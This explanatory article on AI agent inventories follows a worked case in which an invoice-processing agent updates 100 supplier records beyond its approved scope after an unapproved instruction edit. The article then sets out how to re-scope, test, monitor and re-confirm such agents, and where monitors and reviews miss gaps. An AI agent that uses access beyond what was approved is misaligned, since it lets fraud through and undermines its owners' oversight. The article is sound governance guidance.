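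The administrator and the clerk both acted in good faith. The request mentioned only look-ups, but the group's role also allowed updates. The clerk wanted the agent to correct outdated supplier details because payments had been bouncing. If Keller simply removed the access, the clerk might build a script or another agent for the same job. IF4IT's *Establish and Maintain the AI Agents Inventory* warns that when an unregistered agent is disabled without understanding the need it served, it usually reappears somewhere less visible. An unapproved task is likely to reappear in the same way.

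### Four possible decisions

**Returning to the old scope** is the right choice when the new work has little value or an unacceptable risk. The company has to remove both the permission and the instruction. If the agent kept the permission, it could still update suppliers when it looked for another way to finish a task. Removing only the permission would leave the agent trying to make updates, and it could look for another route after each refusal.

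The person with authority should approve the wider scope only after a new risk review, because the first review did not consider the new work. For the invoice agent, the review has to cover reads, updates and draft payments together. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a new bank account, the agent could copy the account number into the supplier record and then draft a payment to it. The staff member who releases the payment would compare it with the supplier record and find a match, because the agent entered the fraudster's account number in both.

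The company could split off a second agent to maintain supplier addresses and phone numbers, with its own account, owner and record. It could then stop one agent without stopping the other, and could tell from its logs which one made a change. But it would have two agents to review, and it would need a limit covering both so that they couldn't, between them, change a bank account and draft a payment to it.

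The company can **retire an agent** that it no longer needs or that costs more to supervise than it saves. IF4IT says retirement includes revoking credentials, removing permissions, disconnecting integrations and keeping the evidence for the required period. If a replacement has to take over gradually, the *Handbook* gives the old agent the status "deprecated" until its account can be revoked.

The finance director combines the first two options. On 9 October he approves the supplier reads because they improve the original task by letting the agent compare the bank account on an invoice with the one on file and report a difference. He rejects the updates because they would overwrite the account on file, which the agent needs for this comparison. A clerk will make the updates instead, after calling the supplier.

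### The corrected record

The inventory's history keeps the old record alongside the new one, so an investigator can see what the agent was allowed to do in September.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AGT-014 | Unchanged |
| What it is | Own service account; model version 1, instructions version 1 | Own service account; model version 1, instructions version 3 |
| What it does | Matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepares payments for a person to release | Also compares the bank account on each invoice with the supplier record and reports differences |
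| Owner | Ruth Keller | Unchanged |
| Person who can stop it | Jan Peeters | Unchanged |
| Approval | Finance director, 1 June 2026 | Finance director, 9 October 2026, after a new risk review |
| Tools and operations | Read messages; read purchase orders; create draft payments | Also read supplier records |
| Explicitly excluded | No entry | Creating, updating or deleting supplier records; reading supplier contracts |
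| Data sources | The invoice mailbox; purchase orders | Also the supplier database, through the purchasing system only |
| Sensitivity labels | Internal and Confidential allowed; Restricted prohibited | Unchanged |
| Permitted actions | Read, DraftWrite | Unchanged |
| Volume and timing | At most 60 API calls a minute, at any hour | Also at most 18,000 API calls a month |
| Expected load | 1,000 invoices a month, 10 API calls each | 1,000 invoices a month, about 12 API calls each |
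| What the credentials permit | Everything above, and also supplier contracts | Everything above, and also supplier contracts; no supplier updates |
| Evidence | No entry | Case file with logs, cause, risk review and test results |
| Last confirmed | 1 June 2026 | 12 October 2026, by Ruth Keller |
| Next confirmation | No entry | 12 January 2027, or after any change to the model, instructions, permissions, tools or owner |
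| Status | Active | Active; restricted from 1 to 12 October |

Version 2 of the instructions was the clerk's edit, which nobody approved. Version 3 tells the agent to compare bank accounts and report differences without changing the supplier record. The limit of 18,000 calls allows for 1,500 invoices at 12 calls each. It stays fixed when the baseline is recalculated, so gradual growth in the workload cannot raise it.

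The bill cannot confirm the correction, because removing the 100 updates lowers it only from $300 to about $296 a month.

### Why the logs cannot write the record

Keller could have saved several days by copying the agent's September activity into the record. The approved list would then have included updates to supplier records. The agent would still have been changing bank details, but the share of calls outside the approved scope would have fallen from 16.7% to zero, so the alerts would have stopped.

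The correct decision also brings that share to zero, so the dashboard looks clean in both cases. The difference is whether someone with authority considered the new work and could have refused it. A log shows that the agent updated 100 supplier records, but not whether the company wanted it to.

Logs are still useful for drafting the questions. IF4IT advises companies to mark records they import from an agent platform as "harvested" until a person has reviewed them. A company can treat observed behaviour the same way, by listing each new call type as a proposal that takes effect only if somebody accepts it.

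Keller should also remove the 100 updates from the observed baseline's training data and keep the reads.

### Testing the correction

Before the agent returns to full service, somebody should check the permissions and the monitor. The tests use a dummy supplier, contract and payment.

| Test | Expected response from the system | Expected alert |
|---|---|---|
| The agent processes an invoice and reads the supplier record | Accepts | No |
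| Somebody uses the agent's account to update a supplier record | Refuses | Yes |
| Somebody uses the agent's account to query the supplier database directly | Refuses | Yes |
| Somebody uses the agent's account to read a supplier contract | Accepts | Yes |
| Somebody uses the agent's account to release a payment | Refuses | Yes |

The tester should send the prohibited requests directly rather than through the model, because the model might decline to make them, leaving the permissions and the monitor untested. The contract test is particularly important because the purchasing system still accepts that request, so only the monitor can detect it.

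Keller can also run September's log through the corrected list. Of the 12,000 calls, exactly 100 should produce alerts. If 2,000 do, nobody has added the approved reads to the monitor. If none do, somebody has approved the updates by mistake. On 12 October, after the tests pass, Keller signs the record and Peeters lifts the restriction.

### Calendar and event triggers

Keller's re-confirmation followed an incident. Most records should be re-confirmed without waiting for one. A company can schedule re-confirmation for set dates, require it after certain events, or do both.

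Calendar reviews can be slow to find a change. If an expansion starts at a random point between two quarterly reviews, the next review is about a month and a half away on average. At 100 updates a month, the invoice agent would have changed 150 supplier records by then. With annual reviews, the average would be 600. If the change itself triggered a review within two working days, the agent would have made about nine updates.

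*Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, FSI-AgentGov's set of inventory tests, uses both methods. It divides agents into three zones, with the highest risk in Zone 3.

| Requirement | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-confirm after a material change | Within 30 days | Within 7 days | Within 48 hours |
| Share of changes that must meet the deadline | 95% | 99% | 100% |
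| Search for new and changed agents | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
| Check that every agent has an owner | Quarterly | Monthly | Monthly |

If the same group of tests fails in two consecutive cycles, the company must apply the next zone's schedule until it has two clean cycles. FSI-AgentGov set these deadlines itself and tells companies to recalibrate them to their own systems.

An event trigger works only if the company has defined the right events. The playbook counts changes to connectors, knowledge sources, models and sensitivity scope as material. The invoice agent's problem began with a group membership and an edited instruction, and neither is on that list. *Control 1.2* compares permissions between cycles, but its snapshot covers permissions granted directly to an application and could miss one inherited from a group. IF4IT's list is better because it includes changes to instructions,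 permissions, models and owners, as well as incidents.

Some expansions happen without an event that would prompt a review. When the travel-booking agent starts forwarding hotel bills to another agent, neither agent's settings change. A scheduled review is a useful backstop in these cases if the reviewer checks recent activity as well as settings.

IF4IT recommends more frequent reviews for agents with greater authority. Suppose a company has 500 agents and each review takes half an hour. Reviewing all of them quarterly would take 1,000 hours a year. Reviewing the 50 riskiest quarterly and the others annually would take 325 hours, and the company could use some of the time saved for closer inspection.

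### Missing owners

Nobody can re-confirm a record if its owner has left. The inventory playbook requires a new owner within 30 days for Zone 1, 14 days for Zone 2 and five business days for Zone 3. Agents in Zones 2 and 3 also need a backup owner. If both have left, responsibility passes provisionally to the owner's manager, who must acknowledge it or escalate.

A manager who inherits an agent this way may never have heard of it. If Keller left, her manager would become responsible for AGT-014 without knowing why the finance director had rejected supplier updates. The inventory should list the manager as a provisional owner and the record as unconfirmed until the manager has reviewed the evidence. Otherwise the inventory would list an owner for every agent, but some of those owners could not answer questions about their agents.

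IF4IT treats an owner's inability to confirm a record as a finding in its own right. This is sensible because owners would otherwise have an incentive to sign a record, accurate or not, to clear a reminder.

### Owners who approve without looking

Companies already ask managers to confirm who should have access to systems. Bawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, calls these access reviews critical for compliance but "often a checkbox exercise" in which reviewers face long lists. Bawa works for Microsoft and was announcing a product to improve such reviews, so the remark describes a familiar complaint and does not measure how common the problem is. Nothing about AI agents makes careless approval less likely, and their records are harder to judge than a list of employees.

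The form can make careless approval harder. A button labeled "This record is correct" is easy to click without checking the record. A more useful form for Keller would show that the agent read supplier records 1,900 times and updated them 100 times, then have him enter who approved each operation and when. It would include only changes since the last confirmation, with a link to the evidence.

A company can also test whether owners read the forms by adding an obvious error to copies of some of them, such as a tool that the agent does not have, and recording who reports it. Suppose 30% of owners approve everything, while the others notice such an error 80% of the time. If an owner misses one error, the chance that they approve everything rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. After two independent misses, it is 91%. One miss therefore justifies little more than talking to the owner. The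 errors must stay out of the live inventory, where they could change what a monitor treats as approved.

Response times give a cheaper hint. An owner who confirms 40 records in ten minutes has spent 15 seconds on each.

### Independent review

Keller's department depends on the agent, so she has an interest in confirming the record quickly. The inventory playbook requires signatures from three different people in each review cycle. The person who maintains the inventory runs the tests, a governance lead repeats at least one test of each kind, and a compliance officer judges whether the remaining gaps are acceptable. A smaller company could keep the most valuable part of this process by having someone outside accounts payable repeat the supplier-update test.

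Internal auditors also check a random sample of active agents every quarter. They sample 10% of Zone 3 agents, up to 60, and 2% of Zone 1 agents, up to 15. They publish the random seed so that others can reproduce the sample.

Small samples miss rare errors. If 10 of 500 records are wrong, a 10% sample of 50 has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a 2% sample of 10 has an 18% chance. Samples can show whether errors are common, but a sample with no errors is only weak evidence that any other agent's record is correct.

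The auditors' checks also do not compare the agent's calls with its approved operations. They verify, among other things, that the agent exists, has an owner, is in the right state and has a complete history of changes to its record. In September, AGT-014 could have passed every check while it was changing bank details. An auditor should therefore also compare a sample of each agent's recent calls with its record.

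### Measuring the inventory

IF4IT suggests tracking the share of discovered agents that have a record, the share of records reviewed on time, the share of agents with a responsive owner, the time since the latest confirmation, the number of drift findings, and the time between creating an agent and registering it. Each of these measures can mislead a company that looks at it alone.

The average time since owners last confirmed their records hides neglected agents. If owners confirmed 90 records 30 days ago and the other ten 400 days ago, the average is 67 days, which looks healthy for a quarterly review even though a tenth of the records are long overdue. The share of overdue records and the age of the oldest confirmation are more informative. Neither measure can detect careless confirmations, because signing without checking resets the date just as a careful review does.

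The playbook calculates coverage by dividing the number of agents that appear both in the inventory and in a search of the company's platforms by the number that the search found. If the search finds 500 agents and 480 of them have records, coverage is 96%. A company that checked only the agents already in its inventory would report 100%. The playbook calls this practice "reconciliation theater".

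The number of findings is worth reporting alongside the latest test alerts, because a failed log connection also lowers it. The age of unresolved findings matters more than their number. The playbook allows five business days to correct a critical audit finding, 14 business days for a high one and 30 days for a medium one.

### What Microsoft's platform does

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID can automate parts of this work. According to Microsoft, it separates an agent's owner, who manages its settings and credentials, from its sponsor, who is responsible for its purpose and for access reviews. In the invoice example, Keller is closer to a sponsor. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* gives two reasons for these controls: agents accumulate permissions over time, and sponsors leave without handing over responsibility.

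When a sponsor leaves, Microsoft's workflows can assign a new one, by default the departing sponsor's manager. Administrators can also grant permissions that expire. *Control 2.26*, FSI-AgentGov's page on this system, says all access should be intentional and time-bound. Expiry is useful because access ends if nobody answers the reminder, whereas in an ordinary review it may continue.

In May 2026, Microsoft employees said that companies could require sponsors or owners to review their agents periodically but had to handle the reviews manually (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has since documented lifecycle policies, which are still in preview. These policies can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, send notifications and, after a grace period, take action against the agent.

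A second preview policy, for unused agents, notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Microsoft notes that dormant agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended. However, the policy would also disable an agent that runs once a year to prepare tax forms, unless the company excluded it.

None of these features would have detected the supplier updates. AGT-014 was active and had an owner, and the policies check whether somebody still vouches for an agent but don't compare its calls with a written scope. Microsoft's list also covers only agents with identities in its system. IF4IT therefore recommends keeping an inventory independent of any one vendor and using the platforms' own lists as sources for it.

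### Legal duties and advice

Much of the guidance on re-confirmation is advice, even when it cites regulators. FINRA's rules apply to its members, US brokerage firms, and not to the company in the invoice example. Its 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, discusses AI agents for the first time and reminds firms of their existing obligations, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* adds that the report creates no new rules, but FINRA will examine how firms manage AI in practice.

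FINRA lists scope expansion as a risk of agents. According to the consultancy iason, FINRA advises considering whether agents need further controls, such as access restrictions, action tracking and defined guardrails. In a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA observes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, which is a good reason to write exclusions into the record. A brokerage firm's binding duties come from existing rules, including Rule 3110 on supervision and Rule 4511 on books and records. Those rules do not contain the playbook's 48-hour deadline.

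Under the playbook, a US bank's model risk manager should review the agent inventory against two documents on model risk management: Bulletin 2026-13 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2. They replaced OCC 2011-12 and SR 11-7. Both are supervisory guidance, which describes what examiners look for but does not have the force of law. The link to agent inventories is also FSI-AgentGov's interpretation, so a bank should check the documents themselves to see whether they cover its agents.

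Scope expansion can trigger legal duties under the EU AI Act. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of its provider. These include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A company that built the system for its own use is normally the provider already.

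Comparing bank accounts on invoices is not a high-risk use under the Act, but evaluating employees' performance is. If the accounts department bought the invoice agent from a vendor and then began using it to rate its clerks by how quickly they release payments, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system. The agent might need no new tool or permission to rate them.

The obligations for uses on that list apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the obligations to these dates. Under the Act, whether an agent's purpose has changed depends on what the provider stated in its instructions and other documents, which may differ from what the company approved. For an agent bought from a vendor, the inventory record should therefore include both the vendor's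 stated purpose and the company's own.
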